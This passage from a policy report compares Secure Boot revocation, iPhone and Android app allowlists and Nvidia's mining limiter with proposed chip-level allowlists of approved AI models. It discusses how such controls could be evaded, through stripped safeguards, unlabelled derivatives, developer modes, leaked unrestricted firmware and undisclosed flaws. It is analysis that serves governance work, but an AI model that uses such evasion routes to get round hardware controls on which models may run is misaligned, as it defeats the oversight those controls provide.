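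1. It looks for the program's hash or signing certificate in the dbx. If it finds either, it blocks the program, even if the db approves it.
2. Otherwise it looks in the db, and runs the program if it finds a match.
3. If neither database has a match, it blocks the program.

Secure Boot is therefore an allowlist, with a denylist for exceptions. The last program the firmware checks is the boot loader, which loads the operating system. The boot loader usually checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, before running it. On PCs set to start quickly, the firmware may skip some checks, such as those on programs that have not changed since the last startup.

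The platform key matters most, because whoever controls it can change the other keys and both lists. Some manufacturers have mistakenly shipped PCs with a test key in its place. In a case known as PKfail, such keys had become public, so attackers could bypass Secure Boot on the affected PCs.

Secure Boot does not itself report its lists. A separate security chip can attest to them, but an organisation has to set this up. An authority with a model list would need such reports from the start, because otherwise it could not tell which chips had the current list.

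### How Linux gets permission to start

Nearly every PC comes with Microsoft's certificates in its db. Publishers who want their software to start on an ordinary PC therefore send it to Microsoft, which tests it for code quality, safety and compatibility before signing it.

This would be slow for Linux, because separate organisations release their own versions, called distributions. Each distribution has its own boot loader, with its own hash, and updates it often. *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, a July 2026 report by the security company ESET, explains that distributions avoid asking Microsoft about every update by using a small program called a shim, which contains the distribution's own certificate. Microsoft reviews and signs the shim, and the firmware runs it. The shim then accepts any boot loader the distribution has signed, and the boot loader accepts any kernel the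 distribution has signed. Debian, for example, needs Microsoft's signature only when it changes its shim.

An authority with a model allowlist could delegate in the same way. It might approve a university's key once and let the university sign its students' models, so a student with ten experimental derivatives would not have to wait for ten government reviews. But the authority would then be approving models it had never seen. In Secure Boot, ESET found that some shims accept close to a hundred other programs, many of them old and probably flawed.

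Delegation has not made Microsoft's position popular either. Debian Wiki (2026) says that many Linux users resent having a competitor as gatekeeper, but treats this as unavoidable.

### Banning software that already has a signature

A signature shows only that a program passed Microsoft's tests before it was signed. If somebody later finds a flaw, Microsoft cannot withdraw the signature, because every copy of the file contains it. An attacker can bring a copy of the flawed program to a PC that never had it, and the firmware will accept it. An effective ban therefore has to reach every PC that trusts the signature, including those that never used the program.

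The largest early test of this was BootHole, a flaw in GRUB2, the boot loader of most Linux systems. Mickey Shkatov and Jesse Michael of the security company Eclypsium discovered it, according to the company's report *There's a Hole in the Boot*. Red Hat's *Boot Hole Vulnerability*, published on July 29, 2020, says that an attacker who already had access to a computer could use the flaw to run malicious code at start-up, even with Secure Boot on. Every operating system that used GRUB2 with Secure Boot needed a new boot loader and new installers. Then the old boot loaders had to go on the denylist.

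Banning Microsoft's certificate would have taken a single entry, but it would also have blocked a lot of safe software, including the start-up programs built into graphics cards. Even Microsoft's lower-level certificates each cover about a year of signed programs, so the ban consisted mainly of hashes. Debian's *SBAT.md*, a copy of a design document from the shim's developers, puts the total for ordinary PCs at 150 hashes and three certificates.

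These entries took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a PC typically has for its dbx. With earlier bans, the dbx could reach almost 15 kilobytes, so two more bans of this size would have overfilled it. Some older PCs lacked room even for the BootHole entries. The dbx is small because it shares a little permanent memory with the PC's other firmware settings. If an AI chip had to fit its register into 32 kilobytes instead of using its ordinary memory, ten models with as many files as Kimi K3 would nearly fill that space.

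The repairs also caused problems. Red Hat's patches made some computers running versions 7.8 and 8.2 of its Linux system hang at start-up, before the boot menu appeared. Red Hat's *System hangs after POST and the grub menu never loads* traces the problem to a bug in the new shim, which Red Hat then had to replace. For those users, the patches did more immediate harm than the flaw, which Red Hat had rated as moderate.

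The shim's developers estimated that coordinating the ban took each organisation many months of work, and they expected some computers to take years to apply it.

### Banning by version number

To avoid repeating this, the developers of the shim worked with Microsoft on Secure Boot Advanced Targeting, or SBAT, which bans old versions of a program by number instead of by hash. Each start-up program carries a label with its name and a generation number. When developers fix a serious security flaw, they raise the number. The PC stores the lowest generation it will accept for each program, and the shim blocks anything below that. The program's signature also covers the label, so an attacker cannot change the number without invalidating the signature.

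Debian's SBAT document gives the example of a fictional company, Vendor C, that distributes its own modified GRUB. Its program has two numbered labels, one for GRUB in general and one for Vendor C's edition. GRUB is at generation 3 when researchers find a flaw that affects every edition. All the distributors release repaired programs labelled GRUB 4, and an update raises the general minimum on PCs to 4. Vendor C then finds a mistake in its own repair. It releases a corrected program with its own number raised from 1 to 2, and another update sets a minimum of 2 for Vendor C's edition. Later, researchers find a new flaw in GRUB, and the general minimum goes up to 5.

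| Program and its labels | Minimum: GRUB 3 | Minimum: GRUB 4 | Minimum: GRUB 4 and Vendor C 2 | Minimum: GRUB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any distributor's original (GRUB 3) | Runs | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Another distributor's repair (GRUB 4) | Runs | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| Vendor C's faulty repair (GRUB 4, Vendor C 1) | Runs | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| Vendor C's corrected repair (GRUB 4, Vendor C 2) | Runs | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
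| Vendor C's latest program (GRUB 5, Vendor C 2) | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Vendor C's mistake does not force anyone else to release a new program. Once the general minimum reaches 5, the PC can drop the separate minimum for Vendor C, because all the faulty programs have a lower GRUB number. The list therefore stays short. One sample list in the document, with minimums for the shim, GRUB and the Fedora distribution's edition of GRUB, is 35 bytes long, compared with 32 bytes for a single SHA-256 hash.

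Raising a minimum can still cause users unexpected problems. Matthew Garrett, a developer who blogs as mjg59, describes a Windows update that set PCs to reject older generations of GRUB because attackers could use them against Windows. On a PC with both Windows and Linux, an update to one system can block the other. Burmashev (2024) notes in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions* that several vendors' updates that year had stopped such PCs from starting properly.

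SBAT also depends on the shim, because the firmware doesn't check generation numbers. The developers chose this design because changing the firmware of the world's PCs would have taken years. Shims older than version 15.3 don't check the numbers either. In February 2026, ESET reported 11 old shims, all signed by Microsoft, that attackers could use to bypass Secure Boot on most PCs. Developers had fixed one of the flaws in newer shims about ten years earlier, but nobody had banned the old ones. Microsoft had to ban them by hash, which it planned to do in May and then postponed to June 9, nearly four months after ESET's report.

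### BlackLotus and a ban that took years

Microsoft had a similar problem with its own software. BlackLotus, a bootkit that became publicly known in 2023, got past Secure Boot by using Windows boot loaders from before January 2022, according to NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide*. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in later versions, but PCs still accepted the old boot loaders because their signatures were valid.

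Microsoft could not ban all of the old versions by hash, since more than ten years' worth would not fit in the dbx. It began by banning a few by hash and having newer versions of Windows block the rest. In April 2024 it switched to banning the certificate it had used to sign all of them since 2011. This is more thorough, but it also blocks sound boot loaders, including the one that a PC may be using. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) therefore sets out four steps:

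1. Add Microsoft's replacement certificate, from 2023, to the db.
2. Install a boot loader signed with the new certificate.
3. Add the 2011 certificate to the dbx, which blocks every boot loader signed with it.
4. Store a minimum version number for the Windows boot loader, so that later bans need only raise the number.

Windows does not allow these steps in the wrong order, because a PC that banned the old certificate first would have no software it could start from. Even in the right order, the steps can cause problems. Recovery drives and installation discs made before the change stop working. Some HP computers needed new firmware first, and some virtual machines (simulated computers running on a real one) failed to start. The ban stays in the firmware even if the owner wipes the disk.

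Microsoft therefore left the ban optional. It released the first version in May 2023 and encouraged wider use from July 2024. It said it would not make the ban compulsory before January 2026 and would give at least six months' warning. In June 2026 it had not set a date. More than three years after BlackLotus became known, a PC whose owner had not opted in could still start boot loaders signed with the 2011 certificate.

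This is a discouraging precedent for revoking approval of a model. Microsoft knew exactly which programs were unsafe, had a safe replacement for each, and could already update most of the world's PCs. An authority that had wrongly approved a model might have no replacement to offer, and users who liked the model would have less reason to cooperate.

### The certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft's 2011 certificates also had expiry dates. Its key-exchange key expired on June 24, 2026, the certificate for other companies' software on June 27, and the one for Windows on October 19, according to Microsoft (2025).

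PCs kept working because their firmware generally ignores expiry dates. Developers commenting on Jake Edge's 2025 article for the Linux news site LWN explained that a PC's clock is too easy to change and may reset when its battery runs out. If firmware had enforced the dates, many graphics and network cards would also have stopped working on the same day.

But Microsoft no longer signs updates with the expired keys. A PC without the 2023 replacements can still start, and its denylist still blocks everything already on it, but the list cannot receive new entries (Microsoft, 2026). Its allowlist still approves anything validly signed with the old certificates. Maldonado (2026) described the same outcome in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* in late October, after the last certificate had expired.

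Most PCs seem to have received the replacements in time. *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (Windows Latest, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent nearly two years on a cautious rollout before extending it in June 2026 to most of the consumer PCs it still supports. *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (Edge, 2025) quotes the maintainer of a Linux update service, who put the success rate at about 98 per cent for the new key-exchange keys and 99 per cent for the new db certificates. Some updates failed because the PC's firmware memory was too cluttered to fit them, a problem more common on older PCs. One manufacturer had lost the secret half of its platform key, which it needed to authorise the change. Other PCs were so old that their manufacturers no longer supported them.

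Linux distributions had little time to prepare, because Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 but did not start signing other organisations' software with the new certificate until October 2025, eight months before the old one expired. Debian responded with a shim that carries both signatures, so it should start on old and new PCs. Future shims will have only the new signature, and old PCs without the new certificate will block them. Some new PCs come with only the 2023 certificates and block older software that was acceptable the year before.

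A missed update would do more harm to AI chips with expiring operating licences. If even 1 per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted missed a compulsory update, about 200,000 would stop, and most of their owners would probably have done nothing wrong. An authority could grant owners a grace period for repairs, but someone who wanted to run a banned model could use that period too.

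### The owner's keys and the off switch

Owners can overrule Secure Boot, which makes it much less of a burden. A Linux user can add a personal key, called a machine owner key, to a list that the shim checks. The shim then accepts software that the user has signed, without Microsoft's approval. An organisation can also replace the keys in the firmware with its own, and NSA's *UEFI Secure Boot Customization* (2020) explains how. PCs that rely only on their owners' keys were unaffected when Microsoft's certificates expired. Most PCs also have a setting that turns Secure Boot off.

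SecurityWeek reported that the NSA prefers organisations to customise Secure Boot rather than turn it off, though they may then have to sign their own boot loaders and drivers. Few individuals seem to customise it. Several commenters on Edge's article said that most Linux users rely on the shim that comes with their distribution.

These freedoms do not defeat the purpose of Secure Boot, which the NSA describes as restricting start-up software to what the owner trusts. Adding a machine owner key requires physical access to the PC, which keeps out malware and remote intruders but not the owner. A model list has to restrict the owner as well. If owners could add their own keys or turn the check off, they could run any model they liked. At most, a chip could let owners make the rules stricter, for example by letting a company ban extra models on its own chips.

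Mistakes would also be harder to repair without an off switch. If the BlackLotus ban stops a PC from starting, Microsoft tells the owner to turn Secure Boot off, restore the original keys, start Windows and repair it, then turn Secure Boot back on. Letting owners turn off a model list in the same way would be unsafe, because anyone who wanted to run a banned model could claim to be making repairs. The authority would need another remedy, such as a signed permission that lets one chip ignore the list for a day, and staff to decide who gets one.

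### Version numbers for models

SBAT can ban hundreds of programs with one number because they all descend from the same project, and each new generation replaces the one before. Companies that modify GRUB keep its label, and they have good reason to adopt the latest fixes because their software will not start without them.

Models do not fit this pattern as well. Moonshot could label Kimi K3 generation 1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro generation 2, but the newer model would not necessarily be safer. A repaired GRUB does the same job as the old one with fewer flaws, so users lose little when the old one stops working. A new model is usually more capable than its predecessor, and its capabilities may be what worries the authority. A rule that blocked everything below the latest generation could push users from a fairly harmless model to a more dangerous one.

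A minimum number would be more useful if a developer found a mistake in a model's safety training and released corrected weights. Suppose an authority had signed K3, six compressed versions and the law firm's fine-tune, all with the label K3 1. Raising the minimum to 2 would block all eight, with no need to list their hashes. But the law firm could not copy the correction into its own model the way Vendor C can copy a few lines of repaired code into its GRUB. It would probably have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected weights, test the result and get it signed again.

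Someone would also have to make sure every derivative had the right label. The law firm might leave out the K3 label by mistake, or on purpose to avoid future bans, and the authority would need a similarity test to notice. With GRUB, a small group of distributors and reviewers can check the labels, but the derivatives of a popular model like Qwen come from publishers who mostly have no connection to its developer.

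Many derivatives of open-weight models would have no label. Somebody who strips K3 of its safeguards has no reason to label the result as K3, and Moonshot cannot make them. An allowlist would still block the model because it is unsigned, but a denylist would have no label to compare with its minimum version. Burmashev likewise notes that on PCs, SBAT supplements the signature check and does not replace it. Version numbers could therefore be used to revoke approvals on an allowlist, but a denylist of open-weight models would still have to rely on hashes or similarity tests.

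## Phones that run only approved apps

The iPhone's allowlist covers every app and, unlike Secure Boot, cannot be turned off. Apple has decided which apps iPhones may run since it opened the App Store in 2008. Android phones have traditionally let their owners install almost any app, but Google is now requiring developers to register first. Apple examines each app, while Google's new rule concerns only who made it.

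### How an iPhone checks an app

Apple's security guide describes a chain of signature checks that begins when the phone starts:

1. The processor runs start-up code that Apple fixed in the chip at manufacture. This code contains Apple's public key and uses it to check the signature on the boot loader.
2. The boot loader checks Apple's signature on the kernel of iOS, the iPhone's operating system.
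3. The kernel runs an app only if it has a valid signature from Apple or from a developer to whom Apple has issued a certificate.
4. While the app runs, the kernel checks each small block of its code on loading it, in case somebody has altered the app since its installation.

The last step resembles SILK, the design that rechecks a model's weights as the chip reads them.

Apple also prevents owners from returning to an older, flawed version of iOS. To install any version, a phone needs a signature from Apple's servers that is valid only for that phone and that installation. Apple stops issuing signatures for an old version soon after replacing it.

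These checks cover an app's code but not the data it uses. PocketPal AI, which Apple has approved for the App Store, can download open-weight models from Hugging Face and run them on the phone without anyone having approved the weights. The strictest allowlist in mass use would therefore not stop someone from running a banned model small enough to fit on a phone.

### App Review and notarisation

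A developer pays Apple $99 a year and proves their identity before offering apps in the App Store. Apple's staff and software review every app and every update against rules on safety, performance, business, design and law. Apple says it reviews 90 per cent of submissions within 24 hours. In 2024 it reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions and rejected more than 1.9 million, or about a quarter. Developers can correct a rejected app and submit it again, so a rejection doesn't always keep an app out of the store.

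Apple handles about 21,000 app submissions a day, roughly eight times the number of models added to Hugging Face. During its 2021 court case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, Apple said that about 500 reviewers handled about 100,000 submissions a week. If each reviewer works 40 hours a week, that leaves 12 minutes per submission. That may be enough time to check whether an app matches its description, but not to test whether a model is safe.

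In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act made Apple allow other app stores from March 2024. Apple still has to sign every app they offer, after a narrower review called notarisation. Software and staff check that the app works, contains no known malware and does what its developer claims, but they do not apply Apple's standards of taste or most of its business rules. In February 2025, for example, Apple notarised a pornography app for a rival store while saying it would never allow the app in its own. (On Macs, notarisation is only an automatic scan, and the owner can override it.)

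The rival stores left Apple with fewer reasons to refuse an app, but it could still do so. In June 2024 it declined to notarise UTM SE, an app that runs old PC operating systems, then approved it a few weeks later.

### Routes for developers and researchers

Anyone with a free Apple account can put their own app on their own iPhone, but the app stops working after seven days unless they sign it again. Paying developers can test an app on up to 100 iPhones. Since 2022, owners have first had to switch on Developer Mode and restart the phone. Developer Mode lets the phone accept signatures from developers as well as from the App Store, but it does not turn off the signature check.

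Large organisations can pay Apple $299 a year to distribute apps to their own employees without review. In January 2019 it emerged that Facebook was using this arrangement to distribute an app that collected data from members of the public, including teenagers. Apple had approved Facebook as a developer but had never examined the app. When Apple withdrew Facebook's certificate, the harmless apps that Facebook's employees used for their jobs also stopped working. Apple restored access about a day later.

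Security researchers need deeper access than Developer Mode provides. Since 2020 Apple has lent some of them special iPhones that run any software they like, including a replacement for Apple's kernel. Researchers apply for a phone, borrow it for 12 months with the option to renew, and may not use it as their personal phone. Apple said in 2023 that researchers had used these phones to find 130 serious flaws.

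### How well the iPhone's list has held

A jailbreak lets owners remove the iPhone's restrictions and take full control of its software. In September 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. That code is permanent, so Apple could not repair phones it had already sold. By the end of 2025, more than two years after the iPhone 15 went on sale, nobody had publicly released a jailbreak for it or for any newer iPhone. Narrower flaws did let some owners install unapproved apps on certain versions of iOS.

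Attackers may be able to break into a phone even when no jailbreak is public. In June 2023 the security company Kaspersky announced that attackers had secretly taken over its staff's iPhones. People who find flaws that allow this can sell them to governments and spyware companies, so they have little reason to publish them. Someone who found a similar flaw in a chip with a model list might also keep it private, and the authority would see no sign that the list had failed.

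Harmful apps have also passed Apple's review. In September 2015 researchers found malicious code in App Store apps whose developers mostly had no idea it was there. According to internal emails released in the Epic case, it affected more than 2,500 apps and 128 million customers. Checking the developers' identities would not have helped, because they were honest. In February 2025 Kaspersky found apps in both Apple's and Google's stores that searched people's pictures for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. The ones in Google's store had more than 242,000 downloads.

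### Android's register of developers

Google announced its rule in August 2025. *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) compares it to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. Google would confirm who a developer was but would not review the app. This is meant to stop criminals from returning under a new name each time Google removes one of their apps. Brazil's banking federation and the governments of Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the plan.

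The rule applies to certified devices, meaning phones that come with Google's services. Frey wrote that from September 2026, any app installed on such a phone in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand would have to come from a registered developer. The version that took effect on September 30 covered only seven app stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, the rule did not yet apply to other stores or to sideloading (installing an app directly, such as from a website). The apps that had caused most of the concern were therefore still exempt.

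That exemption is due to end. Google will extend the rule to every country from January 2027. It will start with the same seven distributors and add all other sources over several months (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

Google can add this check to phones that people already own, because it arrives through Google Play services, which Google updates automatically. It works on any certified phone with Android 7 or later. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) says that a new system service for the check began reaching most devices in June. Google also had a head start on registration, because it had required developers on Google Play to verify their identities since 2023, and it registered 99 per cent of Play apps automatically. An authority with a list of AI models would have neither advantage, because the owners of data-centre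 GPUs decide when to update their firmware and Hugging Face does not make publishers prove who they are.

### The exception for experienced users

Google had not mentioned any exception for sideloading unregistered apps when it announced the rule. After complaints, Google (2025) said in November that it would build one, and it reached the first phones in August 2026. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, explains the steps:

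1. The owner turns on developer mode in the phone's settings.
2. The owner confirms that nobody is coaching them.
3. The phone restarts, which ends any call or remote connection that a scammer might be using, and the owner unlocks it again.
4. The owner waits one day, then confirms the choice with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
5. The owner allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The phone still shows a warning before installing each one.

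The delay is there because scammers often keep victims on the phone and frighten them into acting at once. Developers can skip it by installing apps from a connected computer with a tool called adb.

This is a sensible design against scams, but it inconveniences the people Google says it wants to accommodate. In a poll of *Android Authority* readers, 82 per cent called it overkill or said it makes Android less open (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Readers of an Android news site who choose to answer a poll don't represent phone owners in general, but they probably resemble the people who would use the exception.

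### What registration costs

Developers pay $25 and provide government identification, according to Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). They also provide a legal name, address, email and phone number, according to Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*. Google says registering an app takes less than ten minutes.

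Students and hobbyists can get a free account without showing government identification, but they can share their apps with only 50 devices, a limit Google raised from 20. According to Android Authority, when Google first described these accounts, the user had to find a unique identifier on their phone and send it to the developer, who then authorised that phone.

| What somebody wants to do | iPhone | Android phone once the rule covers all sources |
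|---|---|---|
| Offer an app to the public | $99 a year, identity check, review of every version | $25, identity check; stores may add their own review |
| Share an app with a few testers | $99 a year, up to 100 iPhones | Free, no government ID, up to 50 devices |
| Run their own app on their own phone | Free, but must sign it again every seven days | Free, from a connected computer |
| Install an app from an unregistered developer | No official route | Allowed after a one-day wait |

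Google says that registered apps account for more than 99 per cent of Android installs. Popular apps dominate that figure, so it is a poor measure of how many apps or developers the rule will shut out. If one app has a million installs and 1,000 others have five each, registering only the first covers 99.5 per cent of installs but leaves out 99.9 per cent of the apps. An authority that approves AI models could likewise allow nearly everything that people download and still block most derivative models.

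### F-Droid's objection and Google's replies

The best-known critic is F-Droid, a store with about 5,000 free, open-source apps. It has its own allowlist, based on content. Its team checks an app's public source code, according to heise online's *F-Droid*, and doesn't need to know who wrote it. F-Droid says it cannot make volunteer developers register with Google. It cannot register the apps itself either, because that would mean taking over their identifiers and the exclusive right to distribute them. Google's plan also allows only one signature per app, according to daily.dev's *F-Droid says Google’s Android developer verification plan is an ‘existential’ threat*, but F-Droid and the original developer may each sign their own copy of the same app.

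Keep Android Open, a campaign that F-Droid started, objects that malware authors can register while dissidents and activists often cannot safely. It also points out that the exception is part of Google Play services, so Google could tighten or remove it without updating Android. More than sixty organisations from over twenty countries had signed its open letter by late April 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Keep Android Open*.

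Google replied that Android was still open. It confirmed in September 2025 that adb would keep working without registration, and it later added the free accounts and the exception. But it did not say who would control developers' identities and signing keys, which Android Authority identified as F-Droid's main question. Google's concessions help individual owners and hobbyists but do little for a store whose users would each have to wait a day before installing an app from an unregistered developer.

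F-Droid has not closed. In September 2026 it announced the largest update to its app in ten years, as Mehta (2026) reports in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*. But the rule does not yet apply to F-Droid, so its survival so far doesn't settle the argument. Accrescent, a smaller store, registered so that its own app would keep installing without extra warnings.

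Meanwhile, a court order in Epic's case against Google has pushed Android to become more open. *Challengers Approach* (Liu and Gedlu, 2026) reports that Google now distributes rival app stores through Google Play. Android users may soon have more stores to choose from, but all of them will be subject to Google's register of developers.

### Whether identity checks reduce malware

Frey wrote in the announcement that Google found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than in Google Play. By March 2026 Google had raised the figure to 90 times, according to daily.dev. Frey does not say whether the comparison counts apps, downloads or infected phones. The comparison supports the claim that sideloading is riskier than using Google Play, but it does not show that identity checks are the reason Google Play is safer, because Google also scans and reviews the apps in its store.

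Google's annual reports on its own store are slightly more informative. Google banned 333,000 developer accounts in 2023, the year it introduced identity checks, and 158,000 in 2024. One would expect such a drop if the checks kept repeat offenders from opening new accounts. But the number of apps Google blocked for breaking its rules rose from 2.28 million to 2.36 million, so the checks do not seem to have reduced the amount of bad software that people submitted.

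Apple publishes similar figures. It closed about 118,000 developer accounts in 2023 and more than 146,000 in 2024. But these counts depend on each company's rules and how strictly it enforces them. They do not measure how much harmful software reached phones, so they cannot show whether Apple's stricter list protects people better. Apple also rejects apps for crashing or breaking its payment rules, so its rejections are not a measure of malware either. The new Android rule had been in force for only two months by early December 2026, and only in stores that were already fairly safe.

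### Approving the author or the content of a model

An authority could run a model allowlist on Google's principle. Each developer would prove their identity once and register a signing key, and chips would run any model signed with that key. As with the delegated keys in Secure Boot, the student and the law firm could sign their own models immediately. The authority would check new developers instead of 2,500 new models a day.

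But the chips would also run a dangerous model from a registered developer until the authority found out and revoked the approval. With apps, the threat of losing an account helps deter scammers because they need many victims and usually want to publish again. Somebody planning one serious attack with a modified model needs to sign it only once, and may not care about losing the key afterwards.

Many publishers of models without safeguards might also register under their own names, since removing safeguards is generally legal. To ban them, the authority would need a rule about what models may do, and it would then be judging content after all.

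Approving content, as Apple does, could catch a dangerous model before anyone ran it. It would also let an anonymous researcher submit a model, as F-Droid lets anonymous programmers submit apps. But reviewers make mistakes. iOS limits the harm a bad app can do if it passes review, because it confines each app to its own files and asks the owner before letting it use the camera or address book. A model list would have no such safeguard, so the owner of a dangerous model that passed review could connect it to any tools they liked.

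### A developer mode for AI chips

A developer mode makes an allowlist easier to tolerate because it lets people write and test software without asking permission each time. On phones it barely weakens security, because most owners never turn it on and the phone mainly has to protect them from other people. On a chip with a model list, the few owners who turned it on would include everyone determined to run a banned model.

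Google's one-day wait gives a frightened victim time to think, but it would not deter an attacker, who can simply wait. An attacker would only have to renew Apple's seven-day signatures each week. Limits on the number of devices would also be too high. Kimi K3's original files take up 1.56 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 20 H100s, so Google's hobbyist allowance of 50 devices would be enough for two copies.

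Google exempts phones in sanctioned countries, so their owners can still install unregistered apps. A similar exemption for AI chips would be even stranger, because it would lift the restrictions in some of the countries that worry the American government most.

Apple's research iPhones are a better precedent for chips, since Apple knows who has each one and can ask for it back. An authority could lend or license unrestricted chips to universities and safety researchers on similar terms, and inspect them periodically. This scheme would burden people who aren't recognized as researchers. A teenager can now learn to write apps with a free account and a phone, but one who wanted to train a small model at home would first have to apply for a chip.

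## Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining

In February 2021, Nvidia began selling gaming GPUs that slowed down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum but ran almost everything else at full speed. Nvidia later called the feature Lite Hash Rate (LHR). It is the closest precedent for a denylist of AI models because it targeted one unwanted use. However, the limiter recognised mining by its behaviour rather than by a hash or signature. Within 15 months, mining software had overcome it completely on most cards.

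### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

Ethereum miners competed to find a code that the network would accept for the next batch of transactions, and about every 13 seconds one of them won new currency. A miner's chances depended on hash rate, the number of attempts the hardware could make per second, and gaming GPUs had high hash rates. Smith and Cutress (2021) wrote in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that professional miners were buying cards by the pallet, and that a single RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day. Gamers found empty shelves or paid resellers. Wilson (2022) found in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* that four models resold for 154 to 257 per cent of their launch prices in the summer of 2021.

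The shortage did not hurt Nvidia at first, because it could sell every card it made. Smith and Cutress suggest that it was worried about losing its regular gaming customers and about what would happen when mining stopped being profitable. After an earlier boom ended in 2018, miners had sold their used cards, which competed with Nvidia's new ones.

Nvidia therefore announced a separate range of mining cards on the same day as the limiter. These had no video outputs, so miners couldn't resell them to gamers. They were also inefficient. The fastest managed 86 million hashes a second at 320 watts, while a gaming RTX 3080 managed 98 million at 224 watts. Miners had little reason to choose them unless the gaming cards got worse at mining or ran out. Nvidia reported $150 million in revenue from mining-specific sales in the first quarter of 2021, according to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential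 hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021).

### How the limiter recognised mining

The first card with the limiter was the RTX 3060, which went on sale on February 25, 2021. According to Nvidia's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), the card's driver looked for "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50 per cent.

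Nvidia gave few technical details about the limiter, but Ethereum mining is unusually easy to recognise. Its speed depends mainly on how fast the card can read its memory, and it reads from almost entirely random places, which games and most other programs do not. The limiter therefore did not need a list of mining programs, since a new Ethereum mining program would have to use the memory in much the same way.

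Smith and Cutress warned that a limiter in the driver would be easy to remove, because miners could modify one driver and share it. An Nvidia spokesman replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the board's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. The handshake relied on signatures, so the card would accept only drivers and firmware from Nvidia.

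Nvidia did not slow the cards it had already sold, as it confirmed in PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. PC Gamer thought that slowing cards people had bought for mining would have been unfair and might have led to lawsuits. It also would not have worked, because owners could have kept the old drivers.

### The driver that Nvidia released by mistake

In March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia released a driver that disabled its own limiter. The driver, version 470.05, was for software developers and people testing early versions of Windows. Two German hardware sites found that an RTX 3060 could mine at full speed with it. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

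By then people had copies, and the card accepted them because Nvidia's signature was genuine. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, notes that the driver had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. The damage was limited because some of the driver's other checks for mining still worked and the driver ran only on Windows, while most large mining operations used Linux.

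The maker of a chip with a model list could make the same kind of mistake. Its engineers would need firmware without the list to test their hardware, and somebody could release it by accident. The maker could reduce this risk by signing test firmware with a separate key that only its laboratory chips accept. Expiring licences that require a minimum firmware version, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, would eventually force ordinary chips off a faulty release.

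Nvidia's fix resembled rollback protection. It restored the limit in driver 466.27, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, and began shipping revised RTX 3060s in mid-May. Later that month it extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. The new cards' firmware blocked any driver older than a set version, according to Smith's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (2021), so the March driver would not work on them. Cards sold before the change kept their old firmware.

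The revised RTX 3060 also detected mining sooner. The original started at 40 million hashes a second and then slowed, while the new one ran at about 21 million from the start, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021).

Nvidia had its partners label the limited versions of the other three models "Lite Hash Rate" on the box and in shops' listings, because those models had first gone on sale at full speed (Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). The RTX 3090, the fastest card, never got the limiter. At $1,500 it gave miners a poorer return, so fewer of them wanted it.

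### How miners regained the speed

In August 2021, about three months after the revised cards went on sale, the mining software company NiceHash announced that its program could reach 70 per cent of full speed on limited cards. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reported that on May 7, 2022, the company announced 100 per cent of full speed on all but two models, and that others confirmed the result. The exceptions were the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte version of the RTX 3080, which had come out that January with a redesigned limiter. On May 19, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that NiceHash had reached 90 per cent on those two models.

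Individual miners did not need any special skill. Once NiceHash had succeeded, they only had to install its program.

Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022, which left the limiter without a purpose. Nvidia dropped it from driver 522.25 a month later without mentioning the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). TechPowerUp saw this as an attempt to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) called that unlikely, since mining was no longer profitable even at full speed. In PC Gamer's test, the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second. The card would have needed about 600 million to break even at that autumn's energy prices.

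### What half speed was worth to a miner

Wilson's figures help explain why miners kept buying cards with the limiter. In his model, the most a miner will pay for a card is proportional to its hash rate. In the summer of 2021, an RTX 3080 without the limiter, which had launched at $699, resold for $1,661 on average and earned about $11.75 a day before electricity costs. The table applies the same proportions to slower cards.

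| RTX 3080 | Full speed | 70 per cent | Half speed |
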